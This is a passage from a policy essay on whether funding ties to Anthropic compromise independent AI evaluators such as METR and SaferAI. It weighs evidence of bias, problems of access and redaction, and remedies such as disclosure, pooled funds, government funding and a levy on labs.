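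Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is concerned less with motives than with whether the public can trust the arrangement, and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. METR's own conflict policy similarly tests whether full disclosure would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders probably would trust METR a bit less after reading about the RAND money. They would probably care more about METR's admission, which Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", a problem that no funding rule can fix.

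### Does the money change the findings?

METR has criticised Anthropic several times. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

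The criticism continued two weeks before Anthropic's listing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the risk report.

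Both reviews are evidence that METR is free to criticise Anthropic, but the May review is stronger evidence. An investor could read the November finding as good news, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull ahead of its rivals. The May review's criticism that a survey in a risk report was badly designed gives investors no reason to buy shares.

An unfriendly finding from a group with conflicted funding doesn't prove that the funding has no effect, since the group might have been harsher if it had other donors. SaferAI, which rates labs' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but has also cut the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may rank first because its safety practices, though poor, are better than the other labs'.

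Medicine has much better data. The Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman links to, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 34% more likely than other studies to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if half of independent studies favoured a drug, about 67% of the manufacturer's would. The usual checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference, so a careful checklist may not catch biased AI evaluations either.

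These figures are most relevant to evaluators that labs pay directly. A foundation that owns shares in a lab is less directly tied to it, and may care more about AI safety than about its investment return. The bias could be much smaller, or could even favor finding more danger.

The effect of AI money on evaluators' judgments would be hard to measure. To detect a difference between 50% and 67% reliably, a researcher would need about 130 evaluations from evaluators with AI money and another 130 from evaluators without it. METR has published eight reviews and tests of Anthropic since October 2025. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that labs publish about their models, and found that labs had carried out 68% of them internally. That leaves about 166 by outsiders, well short of the 260 needed.

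The usual alternative to a somewhat conflicted evaluator is a lab evaluating itself. METR's reviews are a clear improvement on that, even for a reader who only partly trusts them.

Funding can also bias a field by affecting which groups exist. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum essay, asks what happens when donations from a lab's employees become the main funding for the groups meant to oversee the lab. Groups that fit their donors' views would grow and the others would close, without anyone having to order a favourable report. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation to which Coefficient refused $1 million, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rejected applicant will naturally be disappointed, but plenty of other applicants are in the same position. However, Tallinn invested in Anthropic and still wants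 to restrict AI development, so a funder's investments don't always predict what they will pay for.

### Access is a separate problem

An evaluator with fully independent funding would still need the lab to give it access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but readers can't check most of the reasoning.

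METR is unusually open about this pressure. In its report on the Hugging Face breach, it wrote that it had worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stood by its main claims. The pressure didn't come from donors, so replacing METR's donors wouldn't have removed it.

### Which remedies would help?

The simplest way for an evaluator to avoid owning part of a lab is to sell donated shares as soon as they arrive. This does little about donors' own stakes, since an employee who gives away a tenth of her shares still owns the rest. Selling may also be impossible for a while, as it is for most Anthropic staff until spring. Barnes, who had OpenAI shares, recalled that she got only occasional chances to sell and that OpenAI wouldn't let her donate them or put them in a donor-advised fund.

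Disclosure takes very little effort. Transluce publishes the percentages, which is much more useful than a list of names. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists its paid work, including model evaluations for xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. AEF-1 should require more disclosure than it does. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the assessment recorded "No" for the standard's question about whether staff also worked for the company. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for allowing donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and a short statement from each large donor would fix that. But disclosure doesn't change the incentives, and readers have to guess how much to discount the findings.

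A pooled fund stops donors from punishing a particular evaluator. If Anthropic employees supply $3 million of an evaluator's $10 million budget and then withdraw, the evaluator loses 30% of its budget. If they instead put the $3 million into a $100 million fund that an independent committee distributes, and then withdraw it, each evaluator loses only about 3% of its funding. The fund could also hide donors' identities from evaluators, though that would be hard to maintain in a field where so many people know each other. Pooling does little if nearly all the donors own Anthropic shares, because they might all object to the same report.

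Government money has no such link to share prices. METR already gets some from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own reasons to go easy on a lab, especially one about to build a data centre in their country. Public bodies can also have conflicted members. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that a UN panel on AI had ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

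Governments can also help with access. Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The developers still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor may worry about losing the work.

A levy would be better. Labs would pay a compulsory fee to a public body, which would choose the evaluators and have the legal power to place them inside the labs. The US nuclear regulator, whose resident inspectors are a model for embedded AI evaluators, gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses. The sums would be tiny for the labs. METR's $71 million is about 0.06% of what Anthropic expects to keep from its listing and private share sale. The difficulty is passing the law and keeping the labs from influencing whoever appoints the evaluators.

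Without waiting for a levy, donors who own no AI shares could pay for the evaluators, while Anthropic's employees fund theory, fellowships or computing for researchers. METR's new commitments equal only about 7% of what the field spends in a year, so donors could divide the funding this way without underfunding other work.
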